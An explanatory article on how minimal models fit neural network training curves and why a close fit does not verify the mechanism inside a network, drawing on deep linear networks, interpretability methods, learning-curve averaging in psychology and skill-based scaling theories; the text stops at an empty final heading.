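# Fitting training curves with minimal models versus verifying the mechanism inside a trained network

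## What is being compared when a simple model is fitted to a training curve?

A minimal model of neural network training is a simplified system with few variables, such as a short formula or a tiny network, that reproduces chosen features of training, most often how the network's error falls over time. Verifying the mechanism means looking inside the trained network to establish what parts it contains, what each part computes, and how the parts together produce an output. A minimal model can match the error curve closely even if the real network contains nothing that corresponds to the model's variables, so verifying the mechanism requires evidence beyond the fit.

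### Training, loss and the training curve

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between units. An input, such as a piece of text, passes through a series of layers. The intermediate values are called activations, and the last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each possible next word. A loss function then scores the output, and the loss is lower when the network gave the right answer a higher probability.

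Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and each training step moves all the parameters a little way downhill. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples and change η over the run according to a learning rate schedule. They also save copies of the parameters at intervals. These copies are checkpoints, and they let a researcher go back to the network as it stood at an earlier moment.

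A training curve plots a quantity measured on the whole network, such as loss or accuracy, against training time. Training accuracy measures how well the network handles examples it has already seen, while test accuracy uses separate data to measure how well it generalises. The two can improve at different times, as in grokking, where test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data.

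A training curve contains far less information than the network it describes. Saving a network with 400 million parameters at 1,000 checkpoints records 400 billion parameter values, while the loss curve over the same checkpoints has only 1,000 values. Averaging over examples also hides differences in what networks have learned. Two image classifiers can both score 90 per cent on ten equally common kinds of object when one makes occasional mistakes on every kind and the other misses every example of one kind and no others. Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities in deep learning that obey simple laws tend to be such aggregates over many weights and samples. So the averaging that makes a training curve simple enough to model also removes most of the information about how the network works.

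### Minimal models and their free parameters

Some minimal models come from a network's own equations. The classic case is the deep linear network, which is what remains of an ordinary network after a theorist strips out every nonlinear step, so that each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network can compute nothing but linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, though, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives the time course for one pattern in the data, linking a particular combination of inputs to a particular combination of outputs:

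u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Here u is the product of the weights along the path from that input pattern to that output pattern, s is the strength of the correlation in the data, u₀ is the value of u at the start, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. When u₀ is small, the curve is S-shaped. If u starts at a thousandth of its final value, it stays below a tenth of that value for about 2.4 units of time, where one unit is τ/s, and then climbs to nine tenths in another 2.2. A product of small numbers growing in proportion to its own size can therefore produce what looks like a sudden jump in ability, without any sudden event in the network.

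None of the quantities in this formula is adjustable. A researcher can compute s from the data, read u₀ off the initial weights and get τ from the learning rate before training starts. The formula also approximated the curves of nonlinear networks on the same task reasonably well, although the paper says this resemblance is "likely to be problem dependent".

The same formula can also be fitted to the accuracy curve of a large nonlinear network, if that curve is S-shaped. Here s, u₀ and τ are free parameters, which the researcher chooses to match the curve instead of deriving them from the network, so the formula is no longer tied to the network's weights. A close match is not very surprising, because three parameters are enough to set the height, timing and steepness of the S.

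Other minimal models never had such a link, because their builders chose the form to match the curve. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a formula for predicting how a language model's loss falls under any given learning rate schedule. The team trained models under increasingly complex schedules and built the formula from the regularities they found. Its main part is a power law in the sum of all the learning rates used so far, and a correction term accounts for the extra drop in loss when the learning rate falls. After fitting the formula's seven free parameters on at most three training runs, the team could predict loss curves for schedules not used in the fit. By minimising the predicted final loss, they also found a schedule that beat the widely used cosine schedule. They showed that the same law emerges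 in a simplified quadratic problem if the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradients have a certain power-law structure. This gives a reason to think the form is not arbitrary, but the predictions do not depend on checking for that structure in a real language model.

Simon and colleagues call the two approaches "bottom-up" and "top-down" theory. Much work falls between them. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a loss law for kernel regression, a simpler learning method that uses a fixed measure of similarity between data points. It then fits an approximate version to language models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters under one schedule and predicts their curves under two others. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proposes a related form on heuristic grounds, fits it by least squares, and uses it to predict losses for held-out schedules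 and batch sizes. In both papers, the derivation suggests the law's shape, but the constants for the language model come from fitting.

A derivation can also start from a regularity in the curves themselves. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with between about 10 and 80 million parameters, each for the length that makes best use of its computing budget. When they subtracted the part of the loss that no amount of training removes and rescaled the curves to end at the same point, the curves fell on top of one another. This collapse follows if the loss is L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), for t training tokens and p parameters. The best use of a fixed computing budget keeps the last two terms in a constant ratio at the end of training. Dividing by the final value therefore cancels p, and the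 rescaled curve is (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), where x is the fraction of training completed and r = ν/μ. This sum of powers fails for most schedules that vary the learning rate, so for those Qiu and colleagues use a model of the noise in gradient descent. The algebra uses no information about what the networks compute. The collapse appeared in transformers trained on chess games and in plain multilayer networks trained on a synthetic regression task.

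A minimal model also doesn't have to resemble the network to be useful. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) studies sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In ordinary networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise and then hover near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A deep linear network with one neuron per layer reproduces this pattern, even though it does not resemble the inside of an image classifier.

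### Mechanisms, circuits and two ways to test them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit as a set of components in the network's computational graph, together with the connections that carry information between them, that jointly contribute to a particular computation. A circuit therefore describes all or part of a mechanism, though Simon and colleagues note that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

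Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clean example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string must end.

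Gao and colleagues checked circuits of this kind by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what depends on it. They froze a component's activation at its average over the training data, so that it no longer responded to the input. Across their tasks, performance was preserved when they froze everything outside the circuit, but dropped severely when they froze only the few nodes inside it.

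Activation patching is a more selective test than ablation. The researcher replaces an internal signal with the one that a different input produced and observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one layer's activations overwritten by the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. Ablating the layer might also change the answer, but perhaps only because the layer helps the model handle English or recognise a statement of fact. Patching holds those features constant because both prompts share them. Both tests have pitfalls. For example, a backup component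 can take over from an ablated one.

### Four claims of rising strength

With these tools in hand, it is possible to separate four things that someone might mean by saying that a minimal model "explains" training:

1. The model fits the observed training curve.
2. The model predicts training curves from new conditions, without refitting.
3. Researchers can measure the model's variables inside the network, and those variables change during training as the model predicts.
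4. Changing those internal parts changes the network's behaviour as the model predicts.

The first claim does not imply the third or the fourth. In the linear network, u was the product of particular weights. When the same S-shaped formula fits the accuracy of a large transformer, the fit does not show which weights u corresponds to, or whether it corresponds to any.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally, using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is whether A varies with B, the middle rung is whether changing A changes B, and the top rung is whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. For example, if the activations in some layer predict whether a language model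 will refuse a request, that layer need not be producing the refusal, since an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

Changing the learning rate schedule is a real intervention, and the law that Luo and colleagues found correctly predicts its effect. The law's success on unseen schedules also makes it unlikely that its seven adjustable parameters were merely overfitted to three runs. But the schedule is a setting outside the network, and the law has no variable for anything the network has learned to compute. Its predictions about the learning rate can therefore be reliable without being evidence for or against the third and fourth claims.

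Measurement provides weaker evidence than intervention. Induction heads are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copy what followed it. Barez and colleagues report that these heads appear abruptly in training, just as models get sharply better at using information in their input. The timing alone doesn't show which change drives the other. For a model of training, the decisive test may be to alter one part of the network or its gradient during the run and see whether learning changes as predicted.

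*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network produce the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps that lead to those outputs. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a valid mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities in the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and yield testable predictions. A fitted loss law can yield testable predictions without meeting the other two requirements.

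The stronger claims justify the extra work because they support predictions that a loss curve cannot. Gao and colleagues found a second circuit, which computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they expected the network to get the depth of long lists wrong, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary dense networks of similar ability.

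### Why researchers can test the stronger claims

In many sciences, researchers could not test the third and fourth claims. Neuroscientists, for example, can record from only a limited number of neurons, with limited choice of which ones and for a limited number of stimuli. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that in an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. Simon and colleagues extend the point to training, noting that researchers know the exact update rule and can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value.

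Researchers can also change all of these. They can overwrite an activation, delete a weight, or set one component's gradient to zero while the rest of the network keeps learning. By restarting from a saved checkpoint, they can compare two runs that are identical up to the moment of the change, which biologists cannot do with a living brain.

Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, because so many parts interact nonlinearly. A complete record of the weights does not show what each weight represents. To find out whether a transformer contains something like u, a researcher must first propose which of its millions of weights, or which combination of activations, to measure.

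## Why can different mechanisms produce the same training curve?

The three systems below improve in quite different ways, yet each of them follows exactly the same S-shaped training curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k sets the steepness and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches one half. If k is 2 and the curve starts at 0.01, then t₀ is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. The curve reaches 0.07 at t = 1, 0.36 at t = 2, 0.80 at t = 3 and 0.97 at t = 4.

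### Three systems, one curve

Suppose the task is to return the input number x. The score on an example is the output divided by the correct output, and the training curve shows the average score over a large set of examples.

System A is a linear network with one unit per layer. It multiplies x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, so its output is ux, where u = w₁w₂. If the inputs have an average square of 1, gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error changes the weights at these rates:

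dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₁w₂)

dw₂/dt = w₁(1 − w₁w₂)

Each weight learns at a speed proportional to the other, because the other scales its effect on the output, so du/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(1 − u). If the weights start out equal (theorists call this "balanced"), they stay equal, and w₁² + w₂² is always 2u. The equation is then du/dt = 2u(1 − u), whose solution is the curve above with k = 2.

System B starts with two predictors, a finished one and an untrained one that always returns 0. Its output is a weighted average of the two, with weight p on the finished one. Training changes only p. The log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 2 per unit of time, which again gives the curve above. Log-odds rise steadily when, for example, a reasoner uses Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses and each new observation favours the same one by the same factor.

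System C has many separate skills, one for each example. Each skill is absent until the system learns it in a single step, and then it works perfectly. The times of these steps follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped much like the normal distribution, with centre t₀ and scale 1/k. The proportion of skills present at time t is therefore p(t), even though no skill improves gradually.

### Telling the systems apart

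Scores on single examples distinguish system C from A and B. At the midpoint, A and B return half the correct number on every example, while C returns the correct number on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The mean squared error also distinguishes them. It is (1 − p)² for A and B but 1 − p for C, so at the midpoint it is 0.25 for A and B and 0.5 for C. Both checks rely on each example using only one skill. If every example drew on hundreds of skills, scores on single examples would rise smoothly too, which makes hidden breakthroughs harder to find in the loss of language models.

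Systems A and B are harder to separate because they give the same output for every input at every moment of training. No measure that uses only their outputs can distinguish them, however large the test set.

Looking inside the network would distinguish A from B. In A, two weights rise together from 0.1 towards 1, passing 0.71 at the midpoint. In B, a working predictor is present from the start, so setting p to 1 would immediately give perfect answers.

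Interventions during training also distinguish A from B. If a researcher freezes w₂ at its starting value of 0.1, du/dt falls to 0.01(1 − u), and the midpoint of A's curve moves from 2.3 to about 68. Freezing the finished predictor in B has no effect because it was not learning. Alternatively, the researcher can halve w₁ at the midpoint, which cuts A's output from 0.5 to 0.25, and set p in B to 0.25 to match. B then recovers at a rate of 0.375 per unit of time and A at 0.469. A recovers faster because its weights are no longer equal, so w₁² + w₂² is now larger than 2u.

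A and B match because different equations can have the same solution, and C matches them because averaging smooths out its jumps. In real research, free parameters can also hide a wrong assumption. Suppose a researcher mistakes A for B, fits k to the curve, and gets k = 2. If the correct output changes from x to 2x, the correlation in the data doubles in strength, and A's score follows a curve with k = 4. A researcher who refits k gets another perfect match and doesn't discover the mistake. Keeping k at 2 would have shown that the account was missing something.

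### What the deep linear network result proves

System A is the simplest case of a result that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli proved in their 2013 paper on deep linear networks. Their networks have many inputs and outputs. They represent the data as a matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, then use the singular value decomposition to split this matrix into separate input-output patterns called modes, each with its own strength s. In data about living things, for instance, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish.

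Weights that serve the same mode reinforce one another, while weights that serve different modes compete for the hidden units. This competition makes the full equations hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights for which the modes do not overlap in the hidden layer, and showed that such modes stay separate throughout training. Each mode then follows its own copy of the equations for system A, with s in place of 1. The difference w₁² − w₂² never changes, so balanced weights stay balanced. Learning a mode takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns first, and its loss can fall in steps separated by plateaus.

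The exact result holds for linear networks trained with squared error when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the learning rate is very small, and the weights start in the special arrangement. The paper gives a version for deeper networks under similar conditions. If the weights start at small random values, the solution is approximate, although it was close in the simulations.

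There is no proof that nonlinear networks follow the linear theory. Saxe and colleagues found only an approximate match, on one task with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features for each. They calculated the strength of each mode from the nonlinear network's inputs and outputs, without using its weights, so the match doesn't show whether the hidden weights also grew as the theory describes.

Reducing the two equations of system A to one relied on the assumption that the layers are balanced, which may not hold in nonlinear networks. *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets* (Basu, Mukherjee and Vasudevan, 2019) found that the layers of a linear network grow at about the same rate, but that this symmetry breaks down in networks with rectified linear units, a common nonlinear component.

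Deep linear networks can compute only linear functions, so *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats them as a model of how depth affects learning, a narrower subject than what a trained network computes.

Minimal models can still show which features of a model were unnecessary. Psychologists had long used deep nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire concepts. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), later work found that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of the same development, including how children's concepts become progressively finer. The nonlinear models' success with those patterns was therefore not evidence that nonlinearity produces them.

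### How averaging misled psychologists

Psychologists have in effect argued about system C since the 1950s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) recounts William Estes's 1956 warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. It illustrates the warning with a simulation of 50 learners over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in one step, but at a different block, so the average rose gradually.

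A remedy, also from the 1950s, is the backward learning curve. The researcher finds the block at which each learner begins a sustained run above some criterion, lines up the learners' curves at that block, and then averages them. When Smith and Ell did this with data from people who had learned to sort striped patterns by a rule, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points from one block to the next.

The alignment can itself create part of such a jump, because a learner who scored well just before the criterion block would have met the criterion earlier. Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating 676 types of learner with known abilities, and found almost no distortion at the scores people actually achieved.

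The aligned data also let Smith and Ell reject models that the average could not rule out. One was ALCOVE, which sorts new items by their similarity to remembered ones and learns by gradient descent. ALCOVE could match the gradual average well, but when they simulated it with 8,960 combinations of parameters, they found that it could not reproduce the jumps. They conclude that "humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks". This goes further than their evidence, because deep linear networks also learn by gradient descent and can stay on a long plateau before improving quickly.

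The same ambiguity can arise between real experiments. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, people learned two tasks, and the average curves were nearly identical. Individuals guessed for many trials and then suddenly found the rule in one task, but improved gradually as they memorised the items in the other.

Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve, and psychologists built theories on one such case. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared two formulas for how people get faster with practice. Under an exponential law, each trial produces a fixed proportion of the remaining improvement, while under a power law that proportion shrinks with practice. Newell and Rosenbloom averaged over the participants in each of 15 experiments, and the power law fitted better every time. Theorists came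 to treat the power law as a law of behaviour, and Gordon Logan derived it in his instance theory from a race between stored memories.

In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted learning curves separately for each person and condition in 17 data sets. An exponential law fitted most of these curves better than a power law. The power law had appeared in averaged curves because people learn at different rates. Everyone contributes to the average improvement early on, but only slow learners contribute later.

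Suppose every person learns exponentially, and their learning rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per trial. The average proportion of improvement still to come after N trials is then exactly 1/(1 + N/10), which is a power law. After 90 trials, a tenth of the improvement remains on average, whereas a person who learned at the mean rate would have about one part in 8,000 left. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes a simulation study in which averages of several other kinds of curve also looked like power laws.

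The exponential law might still have fit better in 2000 because it was more flexible. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) tested this on the same 17 data sets, with a method that accounts for flexibility and estimates how well each formula would predict new data. The analysis also allowed for a slow start. Exponential laws did best in 15 data sets, and the other two involved mental arithmetic. So a theory that derives a power law for each individual had matched a curve that most individuals do not follow. Researchers in other fields have also continued to trust average curves. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes slow, incremental learning as a "largely unchallenged belief in modern systems neuroscience".

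### What individual curves leave open

Even without averaging, the curves do not distinguish between systems like A and B. In 2004 Charles Gallistel and colleagues reported that many individual animals in conditioning experiments switch abruptly from hardly responding to responding at close to their full rate. The group average rose gradually largely because the animals switched at different times.

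The psychologist Harris then studied individual rats learning to approach a food tray, and fitted their responses with the kind of curve that Gallistel's group had suggested. Responding often began late but then increased relatively gradually. A second model, which fitted each rat equally well, assumes that the strength of the association grows from the first trial, fastest at the beginning, and that the rat responds only once the strength passes a threshold. A delay in behaviour can therefore mean that learning started late, or that it started at once and had no visible effect for a while. Similarly, a neural network can improve while its accuracy stays the same, because accuracy counts an answer only as right or wrong.

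A case even closer to system B comes from research on practice. People's speed sometimes improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as they begin to remember answers instead of working them out. Evans and colleagues describe two explanations. In one, calculation and memory run in parallel on every trial, and the faster process supplies the answer. In the other, people use only one of the two on each trial, and they become more likely to use memory as they practise.

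The average response time may not distinguish these accounts, but the full distribution of times can help. A mixture of two methods can produce two clusters of times, one slow and one fast. In one data set with many sudden transitions, Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential law fit clearly better than the alternatives they tried. But the individual responses included occasional slow answers late in practice, as if people had briefly returned to calculating. Evans and colleagues judged the delayed exponential inadequate for that data set because it could not account for these slow answers.

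### When a good fit is evidence

An adjustable parameter can also make the wrong law fit a practice curve. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed a more general power law with a parameter, P, for practice before the experiment. Under this law, the proportion of the remaining improvement gained on trial N is about r/(N + P), where r is the learning rate. If P is 1,000 and r is 100, that proportion falls only from 0.1 to 0.091 over 100 trials, so the curve is almost exponential. A researcher who fitted this law to someone who actually learned exponentially could get an excellent match and wrongly estimate that the person had already practiced for a thousand trials.

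Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, made this kind of problem a general criticism of psychological modelling. They argued that before taking a close fit as support for a theory, a reader needs to know three things that the fit alone doesn't show: which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely those results were beforehand.

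System C can produce any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling if the researcher can choose when each skill appears. System B can too if the researcher can choose how p changes over time. A good fit to either is therefore very weak evidence for its mechanism. System A has no free parameters, so it could not have fitted a different curve, and a match to its prediction is much stronger evidence.

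Noise can hide the small differences between similar formulas. The logistic and cumulative normal curves are both S-shaped and stay within about 0.01 of each other when matched as closely as possible. An accuracy near one half measured on 50 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.07, which is far too large to tell the two curves apart. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 questions.

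The case for an S-shaped model of training is often weakest in showing that the data could easily have turned out differently. Accuracy usually starts low and levels off at a higher value, so a flexible S-shaped formula was likely to fit whatever the mechanism was. Averaging can make a good fit even more likely. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects* found that two standard models of how people judge and identify stimuli often fit averaged data very well even when they fail for every individual.

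Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied to this criticism in 2002. Roberts and Pashler had said they knew of no lasting theory that was first supported only by good fits of the uninformative kind. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Kepler's work on planetary orbits. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler rejected the psychological examples as flawed. They accepted the others as good science, but their reason supported their own argument. It was clear what each theory ruled out, so the data could easily have contradicted it.

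Under this answer, a good fit can be strong evidence when failure was a real possibility, which narrows the disagreement considerably. Kepler's case also shows the limits of such evidence. His ellipses matched the planets' orbits very well, but he wrongly thought that a force resembling magnetism swept the planets around the Sun. Likewise, systems A and B share an equation for p, so even a perfect result in a demanding test of that equation would not show which system a researcher was studying.

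## Does a smooth loss curve show that networks learn separate skills one at a time?

Language models reach a lower loss when they are larger and train for longer, and the improvement is usually smooth. It often follows a power law, in which the part of the loss that training can remove is roughly proportional to N^(−α) for a network with N parameters. The scaling exponent α measures how much size helps. If α is 0.34, a network ten times larger has 54 per cent less removable loss.

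The smooth curve could be an average over thousands of sudden gains, as in system C, or the result of gradual progress everywhere. Because either could produce a smooth curve, researchers who favour separate skills have looked for evidence in the value of the exponent and inside the networks.

### The Quantization Model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn indivisible units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A quantum might be the ability to retrieve a fact or carry out a step of arithmetic. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that networks learn the most useful quanta first. They also assumed that usefulness follows a power law, so that the nth most common quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to n^(−a), where a is greater than 1.

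In the simplest version, each example depends on one quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss on its examples by the same amount. The removable loss of a network that has learned the first n quanta then comes entirely from the ones it lacks:

L − L∞ ∝ Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ k^(−a) ≈ n^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is a − 1. For training time, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a quantum half as common takes twice as long to learn. Learning the nth quantum then takes time proportional to n^a, so after S steps the network has learned about S^(1/a) quanta. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives a step exponent of (a − 1)/a.

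The artificial task used to test the model had 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to learn which three of the 100 bits mattered and determine whether the number of 1s among them was odd or even. Extra bits in the input identified the subtask, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

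Because the researchers built the separate subtasks into the data, the experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a power law, but not whether language contains such skills. Some of the predictions were also inaccurate. The predicted step exponent was 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. Part of the reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.81, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, so something else must also have contributed to the error.

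### Searching for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues then examined seven models from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. Across the six smallest, the average loss fell as the number of parameters grew, with an exponent of about 0.083, which would imply that a is 1.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the estimate.

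The loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, while the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The Quantization Model can explain both patterns, because a token with a sudden drop might depend on one quantum and a token with gradual improvement on many. Neither pattern, therefore, could have been evidence against it.

The team used gradients to look for the quanta themselves. If two predictions rely on the same part of a network, training on either one should adjust many of the same parameters. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, computed the gradient for each, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers.

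The sizes of the groups should also follow the power law. When the team ranked the groups by size, the slope was about −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and described the agreement as tentative. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, so almost any exponent that researchers have reported for language models would have agreed with the measurement. On the artificial task, where the correct slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

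The groups are also weak evidence that skills are discrete, because the clustering algorithm divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests. Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and accepted that a smooth account of scaling might be simpler.

### Three models of how skills compete

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a larger departure from the expected learning times and explained it differently. They trained a small network on two odd-or-even tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long, and it began to improve rapidly only after the network had finished learning the common one. They called this the Domino effect and built three minimal models to explain it.

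The Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in the space of the network's parameters. The distance that training has moved along the direction tᵢ from the starting point θ₀ gives the skill's level, sᵢ:

sᵢ = (θ − θ₀) · tᵢ

L = Σ pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the skill's frequency. The model assumes that skills contribute independently to the loss and that each skill depends linearly on the parameters. Skill levels can take any value, so nothing in the equations makes learning sudden.

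How quickly each skill improves depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Under ordinary gradient descent, if the skills' directions are perpendicular, each skill improves at a rate proportional to its frequency, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. SignGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each parameter and moves every parameter by the same amount. When one skill is much more common, its gradient determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill hardly improves until the common one is almost complete. In simulations with SignGD, the rare skill took about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was.

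Liu and colleagues first saw the Domino effect in a network trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. In the Geometry model, Adam gave results between gradient descent's and SignGD's, and the delay kept growing as the second skill became rarer. The model therefore reproduces the effect robustly only with an optimiser that the original network did not use.

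The Resource model keeps the competition between skills but leaves out the network's parameters. If uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ is the part of skill i that remains to be learned, then

duᵢ/dt = −η · pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

where η sets the overall speed. The skills share a limited capacity for learning, and each receives a share in proportion to pᵢuᵢ. N₀ represents capacity that goes to waste, and it is the free parameter of the model.

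The Domino model is the special case in which N₀ is zero and each skill is far more common than the next. The most common skill uses all the capacity until it is learned, then the second most common does, and so on. Each skill takes the same time to learn, so learning n skills takes time proportional to n.

Skill frequencies that follow a power law do not meet the Domino model's condition beyond the first few skills. With a = 1.4, the most common skill is 2.6 times as common as the second, but the hundredth is only 1.4 per cent more common than the next. Similarly, Liu and colleagues saw a clear domino effect in the Geometry model only for the first few skills, and only when frequencies fell steeply.

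### What Liu and colleagues fitted to what

The Resource model's single free parameter, N₀, controls the delay that the model is meant to explain. Solving the equation for two skills with frequencies of 1 and 0.1 shows that the rarer skill takes 1.7 times as long to reach 90 per cent if N₀ is 0, about twice as long if N₀ is 0.02, and 7.3 times as long if N₀ is 1. As N₀ grows further, the ratio approaches 10. Because the model can match any delay in this range, a twofold delay is weak evidence for it.

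Liu and colleagues chose N₀ mainly to make the Resource model's curves match simulations of the Geometry model. For every optimiser setting they tried, some value of N₀ gave similar curves. The same N₀ still worked when they changed the number of skills from 10 to 100 or changed how steeply the frequencies fell, so that part of the match was a real prediction. This agreement shows that the Resource model summarises the Geometry model well, but both are minimal models, and neither set of curves came from inside a trained network.

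Liu and colleagues also compared the Resource model with a real network learning three odd-or-even tasks that were equally common. In one version, the network could work out the third answer from the first two. In the other, the third task was unrelated, and the network learned it much later. To match the curve for the unrelated task, they set its p to 0.0045 and raised it to 0.08 after 2,000 steps. Their reason was that gradients on such tasks are tiny at first and grow later. But p was now a number they had chosen to fit the curve, rather than the frequency of the task.

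Their strongest evidence came from changing the network. They trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99 per cent of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, the rarer task took at least twice as long to learn as the common one. They then split the network into two unconnected parts, one for each number, and in most runs the two tasks took about the same time. This supports the main idea of the Resource model, that skills delay one another when they share parameters. It does little to show whether skills are discrete, because skills that improve gradually can also compete.

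### Comparing the exponents

In the Domino model, the number of skills learned after S steps is proportional to S. The step exponent is therefore a − 1, the same as the parameter exponent. The Quantization Model gives a smaller step exponent of (a − 1)/a.

The best-known measurements come from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind project on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. It reported exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The data exponent can be compared with predictions for training steps because data grows in proportion to steps when a model sees each example once. Given 0.34 for parameters, the Quantization Model predicts 0.25 for steps and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the Quantization Model is closer to the reported 0.28. But the ranking reversed when another team refitted the original data and obtained a data exponent of about 0.37.

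Both theories predict a parameter exponent of zero if skill frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law with a = 1, as word frequencies roughly do. The Geometry model did better in simulations with a = 1, 1,000 skills, and fewer parameters than skills, giving an exponent of about 0.34, close to the Chinchilla value. However, the choice of a = 1 is based on word frequencies, not on a count of skills.

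Experiments on trained networks did not clearly favor either the Quantization or the Domino model. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500-subtask problem with several Adam settings. The exponents changed with the settings, and for the best-performing settings they tended to fall between the two models' predictions. Michaud and colleagues had measured a step exponent of 0.45 at a = 1.4, which is higher than both predictions for that value of a (0.29 and 0.40).

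An exponent also depends on what the researcher subtracts before fitting. Suppose the total loss is a floor of 1.7, which no network can remove, plus a part that falls from 0.77 to 0.35 when the network grows tenfold. The exponent is 0.34 for the removable part but 0.08 for the total. The Chinchilla fit includes such a floor, which may explain much of the gap between its exponent and the 0.083 for Pythia.

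### The same power laws without discrete skills

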